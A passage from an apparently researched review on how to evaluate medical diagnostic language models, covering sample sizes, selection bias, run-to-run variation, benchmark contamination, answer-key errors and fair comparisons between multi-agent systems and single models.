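| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 150 | 230 |

The published study plan *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device* states that 468 patients would be enough to confirm a 5-point difference between two ways of recording brain activity if the two disagreed in 15 percent of patients. The formula gives the same number. Disagreement of 15 to 20 percent is also realistic for language models. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the variance of the difference between two models is close to p(1 − p). At an accuracy p of 80 percent, this implies disagreement on about 16 percent of cases.

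By this formula, a 100-case test has at best a 40 percent chance of detecting a true 7-point gain when the systems disagree on 17 percent of cases. About 270 cases would raise the chance to 80 percent. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. With 17 disagreements in 100 cases, the exact test gives a significant result only if the better system is right on at least 13 of them, which is a gain of at least 9 points, so any significant result would overestimate a true gain of 7 points.

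Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, compared Qiyuan 3.0.1, a model for critical care, with GPT-5.1 and two other general models on intensive-care patients in Shenzhen, China. In a pilot with 30 patients, Qiyuan scored 72 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 54 percent. The researchers calculated that the main study would need 156 patients to detect this 18-point lead. They tested 184, and Qiyuan was right in 118 cases and GPT-5.1 in 109. The lead had shrunk to 4.9 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

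The pilot figures are also inconsistent. Qiyuan was right and the comparison model wrong in 7 of the 30 cases, and the reverse was true in 4. That is a difference of three patients, or 10 percentage points, not 18. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold of 0.0083 because they were comparing four models with one another. At that threshold, the formula gives a sample size of about 440 patients to detect a 10-point difference when the two models disagree this often. Researchers can hardly predict the size of a gain from a pilot this small, so it is safer to plan a study to detect the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

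### When no errors appear

A system that misses none of 30 dangerous cases, such as heart attacks, has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate could be higher. If the true rate is r, the chance of no misses in 30 cases is (1 − r)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 9.5 percent. A system that misses almost one in ten such cases would therefore catch all 30 about one time in twenty.

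The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. If an event never occurs in n cases, the upper 95 percent limit for its true rate is about 3/n, or 10 percent for 30 cases. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug studies that observe no harm, and warns that zero observed events do not prove a drug safe.

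Under this rule, a system must detect all of about 300 dangerous cases to support a claim that its miss rate is below 1 percent. If one patient in ten has the dangerous disease, researchers need about 3,000 consecutive patients to collect 300 such cases. A set of 300 mixed cases would contain only about 30.

### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often try several prompts, models or settings and report the best result. If they use the same cases to choose the best version and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high on average, because choosing the highest score favors versions that were lucky on those cases. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

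*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) derives how much picking the best of several systems of similar quality inflates the reported score. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and their errors are independent. On 100 cases, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The best of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true value. If the developers ran the baseline only once, luck could explain most of a 7-point gain. On 1,000 cases, picking the best version would add only about 2 points.

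Real versions of a system tend to fail on the same cases, so luck raises the best score by less. If the scores of the ten versions have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess falls from 6 points to about 4, and at 0.9 it falls to about 2. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They chose 27 because Meta had tested that many versions of Llama 4 before releasing the best. Outsiders seldom learn how many versions a developer has tried, so they usually cannot correct a published score.

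*SOTA or Luck?* estimates that luck inflated the top scores on 14 real benchmarks, none of them medical, by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Choosing a version of a system by its score on a small set of cases increases the risk of overstating its gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies software that rewrites a model's instructions over many rounds and keeps the versions that score well. Measuring the gain on the same items used to select those versions overstated it by an average of up to 10.8 points, and the bias was smaller when more items were used for selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds the same upward bias with mathematics and law questions.

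Choosing a version on development cases and then scoring it on new ones removes selection bias. In the study of self-improvement loops, the researchers scored the first and final instructions on items that had not been used for selection. The estimate from 64 of these items was more accurate than the software's own report, which was based on 64 selection items. If a medical team with 200 cases sets half aside for the final test, the interval around its estimate is wider because the test has only 100 cases, but the estimate is free of selection bias.

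### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same case because it usually picks each word partly at random. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026) gave four models X-rays of 65 broken hands and repeated the test five times in fresh sessions.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
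| GPT-5 Pro | 64.3% | 56.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 50.8% | 61.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38.5% | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 12.3% | 55.4% |

If each model had been run only once, Gemini could have outscored GPT-5 Pro, and Claude could have outscored Gemini. Mistral repeated many of the same mistakes in each run, so consistent results are not necessarily accurate.

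Researchers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Zheng and colleagues did so, then repeated 10 cases three times with each model and got identical answers. However, *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes earlier research in which models with supposedly deterministic settings still varied in accuracy. One cause is that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change with the number of requests a server processes together.

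Averaging several runs gives a better estimate of how a system performs on the tested cases. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, averaging lowers the smallest gap a paired comparison can detect from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But repeated runs cannot show how the score would change with different patients. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, reports confidence intervals from five runs on the same cases and states that they describe variation between runs under fixed conditions. The intervals are therefore too narrow as estimates of how the models would do with other patients.

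Unlike averaging, taking a majority vote creates a new system. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the most common of ten answers from Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right in 55.3 percent of 94 cases, compared with 48.9 percent for its first answer. Voting made no significant difference for the other three models. A developer who reports the accuracy of a vote should give the baseline the same number of attempts, and users will get that accuracy only if they also pay for ten runs.

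### Several answers from one patient

If a system gives the same answer every time, running it ten times on 50 patients provides no more evidence of its accuracy than running it once. If 400 of the 500 answers are right, the correct Wilson interval is still 67 to 89 percent, based on 50 patients. Treating the answers as 500 independent results would wrongly narrow it to 76 to 83 percent. The 16,254 responses in the study by Rao and colleagues likewise came from only 29 teaching cases.

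The same problem, called clustering, arises when researchers score several images or visits from one patient separately. If each patient contributes m results, the variance of the overall score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same patient. With four images from each of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 200 images give an estimate only as precise as 80 independent ones would.

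*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. Clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding by Messing that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60 percent too small. For small sets, however, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, and only a Bayesian model designed for clustered data performed well at every size tested.

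Sometimes the simplest way to keep multiple images per patient from inflating the sample is to score each patient once. The ultrasound study had a median of four images per case but counted one diagnosis for each of its 94 cases.

If five physicians each read the same 50 cases, the 250 readings are clustered by both case and physician. A difficult case can cause five errors, and a weak physician can lower the score on all 50 cases. Adding cases would measure these five physicians more precisely, but learning much about how other physicians would do requires adding physicians.

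### Subgroups

A study with enough patients overall can still have too few with a given disease to measure accuracy for that disease precisely. Zheng and colleagues tested 184 patients, of whom 39 had sepsis, 17 had gastrointestinal bleeding and 10 had severe pancreatitis. Qiyuan was right in all the bleeding and pancreatitis cases, but the 95 percent Wilson intervals for its accuracy extend down to 82 percent for bleeding and 72 percent for pancreatitis.

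Qiyuan diagnosed all 17 bleeding cases correctly and GPT-5.1 diagnosed 13, a gap of almost 24 percentage points. The models disagreed on only four cases, all in Qiyuan's favor. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model one time in eight, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. On the 39 sepsis cases, GPT-5.1 did better, with 23 correct to Qiyuan's 17. Zheng and colleagues did not formally test these differences and warned readers not to treat them as evidence that either model is better for a particular disease.

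Testing many subgroups also increases the risk of finding a difference that is only due to chance. If two systems are equally good and researchers compare them in five separate disease groups, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 can reach 23 percent. With 20 groups it can reach 64 percent. Researchers can limit this risk by naming the important subgroups in advance or by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues used the second method, called the Bonferroni correction, for their six comparisons between models. This correction lowers power further, so a study meant to support claims about individual diseases needs enough patients with each.

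### Guidance for clinical prediction models

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) studied how many patients are needed for external validation of a clinical prediction model, which estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, they repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and recommended including at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

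Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, say such rules are a useful start but too crude, because the right number depends on the model and its patients. They advise researchers to decide how precisely they need to measure each aspect of performance, calculate the sample size for each, and use the largest. For example, to test a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, researchers need 347 patients to measure how well it separates those who deteriorate from those who do not. They need up to 949, of whom about 408 would deteriorate, to measure its calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens.

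Riley and colleagues also simulated studies with 100 patients and a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 60 to 100 percent, so a study of that size could make an excellent model look poor.

*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends these methods and states that a model's complexity does not affect the calculation, whether it is a simple regression or an AI system. Many LLM diagnostic systems name diseases without giving a probability, so the calculations for calibration do not apply to them, but researchers can still choose the precision they want first and then work out how many cases they need. Measuring an accuracy of about 80 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases, and to within 3 points, about 680. Measuring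 a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 points takes about 140 patients with the disease. If 2 percent of the people tested have the disease, finding that many patients means testing about 7,000 people.

### What small sets can do and larger ones cannot repair

Small test sets can reveal large differences. With about 50 cases per dataset, the multi-agent system of You and colleagues, running on GPT-5 mini, was far more accurate on the abdominal cases than on ER-Reason. The approximate intervals for its accuracy, 83 to 98 percent on the abdominal cases and 16 to 40 percent on ER-Reason, are too far apart for chance to be a credible explanation.

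A few cases can also expose a serious weakness. Güler and colleagues included five fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none of them in any of the five runs. The upper Wilson limit for its accuracy on similar fractures is 43 percent, which is too low to rely on it for this task. Small pilots are useful for practical questions too, such as whether the software can read a hospital's records and whether scorers can apply the criteria.

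Adding more cases does not correct a biased selection. Güler and colleagues hand-picked their cases from a teaching website, and every case showed a typical fracture clearly visible on X-ray. A hundred times as many cases like these would give a very precise estimate of accuracy on textbook fractures, but no information about subtle fractures or false alarms in healthy hands.

Adding cases does not correct the error caused by wrong labels either. If a tenth of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a perfect system tested on 10,000 cases would have a confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 89 to 91 percent, which is precise but about 10 points too low.

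Hospitals also differ in their mix of patients, their habits in ordering tests and their style of writing notes. Zheng and colleagues included consecutive patients, which prevented them from picking convenient cases, but all 184 came from one hospital. Testing the models on another 2,000 patients from the same wards would measure their accuracy there more precisely, but it would take patients from a different hospital, even just 200, to show whether that accuracy could hold elsewhere.

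## Tests on public exam questions and published cases

The table lists the main public datasets that researchers use to test diagnostic systems. They range from exam questions written to have only one right answer to emergency records in which even the hospital's diagnosis may be vague.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the cases | Reference diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set | US medical licensing exam | The answer key |
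| *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences | 7,102 cases since 1923 | Massachusetts General Hospital | The final diagnosis in the article |
| Eurorad | 207 cases in the study described earlier | Online library of radiology cases | The diagnosis in the case report |
| MedCaseReasoning | 14,489 cases, 897 of them in the test set | Published case reports | The diagnosis that a language model extracted from the report |
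| DDXPlus | About 1.3 million patients | Computer simulation of 49 diseases | The disease that the software simulated |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI | 2,400 patients | Boston hospital records | The hospital's discharge diagnosis |
| ER-Reason | About 4,000 patients | San Francisco emergency records | The emergency department's diagnosis |

### Where models stand

MedQA questions describe a patient and ask about diagnosis or treatment, so the score only partly measures diagnosis. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran 14 models on the full test set in September 2026. Accuracy ranged from 67.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.7 percent for Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. The passing score is 60 percent, and the paper reports 87 percent for human experts. Results on other licensing exams are similar. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored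 95.6 to 97.2 percent on two years of the Japanese exam.

Published case reports are harder. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started from 98,994 free case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the physicians had weighed several diseases. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, rewrote each report as a case that stops before the diagnosis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the results against the articles. The test set has 897 cases in which the physicians' reasoning was especially clear. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 47.0 percent of them correctly in one attempt. The paper also reports a "10-shot accuracy" of 64.5 percent, which counts a case as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. "10-shot" more often means that the prompt includes ten solved examples, so readers can easily mistake the figure for the accuracy of a single answer.

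The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes clinicopathological conferences, in which a physician reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues, along with the final diagnosis. Researchers usually give a model only the opening description of the case. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), o1-preview's first suggestion was right in 52 percent of 143 conferences, and its full list contained the correct diagnosis in 78.3 percent. Wu and colleagues tested the newer o3 on 302 conferences and found a single-answer accuracy of 43.0 percent. The lower figure doesn't show that o3 is worse, because the two studies used different cases, and physicians scored the answers in one while a language model scored them in the other.

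*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.8 percent on the Eurorad cases and GPT-5.1 scored 89.4 percent. The models read a written description of the scans, so someone else had already interpreted the images.

DDXPlus has the clearest reference standard because software generates each patient from a known disease, but these patients can have only the symptoms that the software's rules allow. Mishra, Arvan and Zalake (2026) report in *TeamMedAgents* that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 56 and 78 percent on DDXPlus, depending on the multi-agent method used.

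The two sets of hospital records contain real notes. In the study by You and colleagues, GPT-5 mini scored 94 percent on the Boston records and 27 percent on ER-Reason. The scores differ so much partly because the reference diagnoses also differ.

### Contamination

Copies of public datasets circulate online, where AI developers collect training text. Few developers publish that text, so researchers have to look for contamination indirectly.

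One way to test whether a model has memorized published cases is to compare its accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the newest text it was trained on. In *Superhuman performance*, o1-preview's lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8 percent of the conferences published before the cutoff and 73.5 percent of those published after it. The difference was not statistically significant. Judging from these percentages, only about 34 conferences came after the cutoff. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a 10-point rise to a 23-point fall, so the comparison cannot rule out a serious effect of memorization.

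The method also assumes that old and new cases are equally difficult. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on MedBullets, a set of exam-preparation questions posted since April 2022, and all of them scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower than on the older MedQA. Either less contamination or harder questions could explain the gap.

Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces exact text from its training data, which *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) calls verbatim memorization. *EarlyDx* (2026) describes such a test on MIMIC radiology reports. The researchers cut each report off halfway through its findings, asked models to continue it, and compared each continuation with the real ending. They also compared it with a randomly chosen report, because radiologists reuse many stock phrases. Two commercial models reproduced a few sequences of ten tokens (words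 or parts of words) from the real endings and none from the random reports. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could still be a stock phrase. The paper concludes that the models may have seen the reports, and that this kind of test cannot rule out training that influenced a model without enabling it to quote the text.

In a looser test of memorization, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. The best models matched the original question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest matched it 9 percent of the time. Some options are so distinctive that a model could infer the question without having seen it, so these rates don't directly measure memorization.

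The same study also suggests that memory adds little to the scores. With the options visible, the models averaged 88.4 percent on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 percent on the others. Even if memory caused this whole gap, it would add only about 2 points to the overall score of a model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions. The effect could be larger if models also remember answers to questions they cannot reconstruct.

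### Altered questions

If a model understands a question, small changes to the wording or the options should not affect its accuracy much. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed the new option was correct.

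| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Accuracy fell by 26 to 37 points for the other three models. The printed confidence intervals are only a rough guide, because all their limits are multiples of 1/74, which suggests the researchers calculated them on 74 questions instead of 68.

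Bedi and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns instead of reasoning, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original version by choosing the best option available, but in the altered version it has to reject every specific option, including a reasonable second choice. People might find this harder too, but the researchers didn't test any. The differences between models are more informative, because all six answered the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly below o3-mini on the originals and slightly above it on the altered versions, so the original scores did not show which model handled the change better.

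In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on medical questions with and without their accompanying images. Without the images, its accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. A model can therefore answer many of the questions from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can read images.

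The researchers then chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Without it, GPT-5 got 37.7 percent right, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing.

GPT-5 may have used clues in the answer options. People who write exam questions choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so if three of five options are types of lymphoma, lymphoma is a good guess. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly 20 percent. The drop is consistent with GPT-5 using such clues, but memory could also explain it. Many of these questions ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so a model that had memorized them may have been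 able to recognize them only by their original options.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. They also found that newer models did better than older ones even on the altered questions, which they regard as a sign of real progress.

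The evidence on reordering the options is weaker. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points without images when the researchers shuffled the options, but this amounts to ten questions, and with images it gained eight. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included a better control, repeating the test with the order fixed. On a small set of reasoning questions, Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points when the order changed and by only 2 points when it stayed the same, so the order affected Grok 4 beyond its ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5 and 3 points.

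Removing the answer options has the largest effect. In a study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, it lowered the average accuracy of 12 models from 82.3 to 50.9 percent across MedQA, MedBullets and MedMCQA (a set of Indian exam questions). A language model scored the free-text answers, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its scores agreed with 49. Part of the 31-point drop comes from questions that make no sense without options, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a baby tooth. Fang and colleagues found a 20-point drop on diagnostic cases, which is probably closer to the effect on diagnosis.

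If a model's score drops after researchers alter the questions, the original score depended partly on whatever they changed. The drop does not prove that the model had memorized the test, because a model that uses clues in the options would also do worse. A model may also keep its score despite having seen the questions, because one that remembers the diagnosis from a famous case report will name it regardless of the order of the options.

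### Wrong answer keys and saturation

Some public questions have a wrong or disputed answer. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) cites a MedQA question that depends on a figure missing from the text version. Physicians who reviewed 100 MedCaseReasoning cases judged the recorded diagnosis both faithful to the article and reasonable to infer in 92 of them, so the recorded answer is doubtful in the other 8.

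Clinicians also sometimes disagree with the MedQA key. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), researchers selected 319 MedQA questions, 80 percent of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. Clinicians answered the questions without seeing the key, and their answers matched it only 51 to 59 percent of the time. The selection favored questions with faulty keys, so agreement across MedQA as a whole must be much higher. Some of the clinicians had trained in Britain, where recommended practice differs from the American standards behind the exam.

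Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for doubtful answer keys by examining the questions that every model got wrong. All 12 models in this analysis missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions in four datasets, and on 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed these 107 questions and another 445 on which the four best models disagreed. It judged 125 keys, about 4 percent of the full set, to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No physician checked these judgments, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

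Errors can be more common in datasets that language models helped to build. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged likely errors in 26.6 percent of 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations. That test does not involve diagnosis, but researchers have built diagnostic datasets in similar ways.

These errors matter most when a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them. The top four models in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal are within 0.7 points of one another on MedQA, a difference of nine questions. If 1 percent of the 1,273 answers in the answer key were wrong, that would affect 13 questions. At this level a higher score can even be a bad sign, since a model that had memorized the key would reproduce its errors. Removing the 125 doubtful questions did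 not change the order of the 12 models, so errors in the key probably do not distort larger differences.

The testing company Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models. On its final leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, led with 96.5 percent, and the next two models each scored 96.4 percent. Researchers have responded with harder questions. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that o1 scored 96.0 percent on MedQA but 44.7 percent on the new benchmark's text questions.

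### How published cases differ from patients

Physicians publish case reports because the cases are unusual. McDuff and colleagues call the journal conferences "diagnostic puzzles" and warn that they do not represent common clinical work. Most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing dangerous, but few journals would publish a report about such a patient. Researchers therefore cannot use published cases to measure false alarms, just as they cannot use the set of four abdominal diseases.

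Patients who never receive a diagnosis are also missing from these tests. Wu and colleagues had to exclude reports without a stated final diagnosis. In practice, physicians often have to decide what to do while the cause is still unknown.

Whoever writes a case report usually knows the diagnosis before starting. This affects which symptoms and test results the writer includes and which irrelevant complaints the writer leaves out. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) measured one part of this effect in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. When they removed normal findings that a physician had to ask about, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, the share of cases in which a model's first diagnosis was right fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

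Accuracy depends heavily on how much of the case history a model receives. Buckley and colleagues divided the cases from 377 conferences into successive events, such as the months at home before admission. After the first event, o3's list contained the correct diagnosis in 27 percent of cases. By the fifth, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. Microsoft's SDBench uses the same kind of case but requires the system to request the findings itself.

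Results on public data may not carry over to a clinic. In dermatology, for example, models did worse on hospital cases than on public images.

### The case for public tests

Public tests remain useful because anyone can repeat them, usually at little cost. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 to run 12 models on all 3,076 multiple-choice questions, which is less than most hospital studies cost.

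These tests are also good at identifying weak systems. A model that fails on a case with all the relevant facts is unlikely to do better with an incomplete record. Wu and colleagues found that models that did poorly on MedCaseReasoning also did poorly on the journal conferences. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, solved 29 percent of the first set and 12 percent of the second within ten attempts, while o3 solved 65 and 62 percent. A developer can use such results to reject a model before involving any patients, but a high score only justifies further testing.

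### CPC-Bench

Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench to test models on more than the final diagnosis in each journal conference. It contains 47,648 questions in ten tasks. Besides naming diseases, models have to propose the next test, find the source of a medical claim, interpret images and list the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The benchmark also includes the successive-events task described above.

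Language models wrote many of the questions and scored many of the answers, so the researchers checked both. Two physicians reviewed 50 text questions and 50 image questions and found one invalid question in each group. The scoring model agreed with physicians on 86 percent of 1,467 lists of diagnoses.

The main benchmark is private, and developers submit their systems to the researchers for testing. This makes it harder to train on the questions, but the case conferences they are based on are published and may be in a model's training data. Buckley and colleagues report similar performance on newer cases.

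The researchers also tested their own system, CaBot, which combines o3 with a search of medical literature and earlier conferences. It answered 81 percent of the text questions correctly, compared with 76 percent for o3 alone. Much of this lead may come from the citation task, where CaBot found the right source for 54 percent of 659 claims, compared with 27 percent for o3 alone. CaBot searched a database that covered every journal used in that task, so its overall lead is weak evidence that it is better at diagnosis.

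To go beyond published cases, Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients whom earlier physicians had been unable to diagnose. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 of them, or 64 percent. For most of these patients, the reference standard was only a suggested diagnosis. Many letters mentioned the diagnosis, a problem called label leakage. CaBot was right on 8 of the 26 letters that did not mention it, or 31 percent.

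## Comparisons with other AI systems

A paper that introduces a diagnostic system usually includes a table comparing its scores with those of other systems on each dataset. Developers often call their system "state of the art" if it has the highest score on a dataset. This means that it beat the other systems in the table on those cases and under that scoring rule. Since the developers choose the other systems, the claim is weaker if they leave out strong ones. It can also become outdated within months, when a new general-purpose model outscores every system in the table.

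### How a baseline becomes weak

A comparison can be unfair even when every figure in it is correct. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine, which sorts patients by "syndromes" (patterns of symptoms) instead of diseases. On more than 2,000 patient records covering 147 syndromes, the system's first answer was right in 47.1 percent of cases. DeepSeek R1, a general model, scored 19.8 percent, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, scored 11.2 percent.

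The new system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than either baseline, and the table has no row for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The system also draws its answers from a database of 241 recognized syndromes, while the baselines could answer in any words. The database reduced non-standard answers by about 32 percent, so some of the baselines' errors may be correct diagnoses under non-standard names. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the database alone cannot explain the margin. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro with the list of syndromes in its prompt would show how much the rest of the system adds.

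A current model can also be a weak baseline if its prompt asks only for the answer. In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 200 MedQA exam questions. It scored 77.5 percent with such a prompt, 87.3 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt, and 89.9 percent when the researchers also took a majority vote over several answers (self-consistency). MedAgents, a multi-agent system running on the same model, scored 85.3 percent, almost 8 points above the model with the simplest prompt but almost 5 below its best result.

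Multi-agent systems also use much more computation than a single model answering once, and providers usually charge by the token. Mishra and colleagues report that MDAgents, another multi-agent system, used about 20,800 tokens per question on a small model, compared with 400 to 1,000 for a single agent. For the same price, the single agent could answer each question 20 to 50 times and take a vote.

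Access to a search tool can have a similar effect, as it did when CaBot searched a literature database and o3 had to cite sources without one.

Some developers copy a rival system's score from an earlier paper instead of testing that system. This is risky because the score depends heavily on the underlying model. Mishra and colleagues list MedQA scores for MDAgents of 39.6 percent with Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and 88.7 percent with GPT-4o. In MedAgentBoard, MDAgents scored 78.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

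A table may also leave out conventional methods, which are programs trained for one task without a general-purpose language model. The evaluation of DeepRare, a system for rare diseases, included the conventional gene-ranking program Exomiser, but many other evaluations compare language models only with one another.

### What a fair comparison involves

A team that builds a panel of agents on GPT-5.2 has to test GPT-5.2 alone to learn whether the panel helps, as Microsoft's researchers did with the models inside DxO. If the team used an older model as the baseline, it could not separate the benefit of the panel from the benefit of the newer model.

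The panel and the single model should then answer the same cases with the same information. If the panel can search guidelines, see solved examples or choose from a list of diseases, the single model needs the same help. Otherwise the test may only measure the value of that help, which a user could give to the single model directly.

Tuning effort should be equal too. A team that tries twenty prompts for its own system and one for the baseline gives its own system more chances to score well by luck. It is fairer to give each system the same number of attempts on development cases and fix both prompts before the final test. Using identical settings for every system is simpler but can also be unfair. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, limited discussions to two rounds and gave panels three agents. This made the systems easier to compare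 but may have held back those designed for longer discussions.

The team should report the tokens, money and time used per case alongside the accuracy. It should also test the single model with the same resources as the panel, for instance by having it answer each case many times and taking the most common answer.

Developers can find out which part of a system produces a gain by removing one component at a time and repeating the test, a method called ablation. You et al. did this for their multi-agent system, running on Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning. The complete system scored 43.3 percent. Removing the step in which agents edit the case and see how the diagnosis changes lowered the score to 23.3 percent, the largest drop for any component.

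The drop of six cases out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the two versions disagreed on only those six cases, and the complete system was right on all of them, the difference would not be statistically significant after correction for testing five components. The 30 cases also look unusual, because the complete system scored 43.3 percent on them but only 22.7 percent on the main test of 100 cases from the same dataset. If its true accuracy was 22.7 percent, it would score 43.3 percent or higher on a random 30 cases about one time in a hundred. You and colleagues may also have used these cases to choose the system's settings.

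Ablation measures what a component adds while all the others remain, so if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little. Removing a component usually also reduces the amount of computation, which may explain part of any drop in accuracy.

### Multi-agent systems against the same model alone

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) met most of these conditions. The study, called MedAgentAudit, tested six multi-agent systems on six public datasets with four underlying models per dataset, for 24 combinations of dataset and model. In each combination, every agent used the same model as the single-model baseline, and all the systems answered the same 100 questions, except that GLM-4.6V answered only 95 on PathVQA because its content filter blocked the rest. The baseline's plain prompt asked for a concise answer, which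 if anything favored the multi-agent systems.

MedQA and MedXpertQA contain exam questions, and PubMedQA contains questions about what a research abstract shows. The other three datasets contain questions about pathology images or scans. Only some of the questions require a diagnosis. The table shows accuracy in percent and how many of the six systems scored above or below the single model.

| Dataset | Model | Single model | Six systems, lowest to highest | Above | Below |
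|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 | 90–92 | 0 | 6 |
| MedQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 91–94 | 1 | 4 |
| MedQA | GPT-5.2 | 94 | 92–95 | 1 | 4 |
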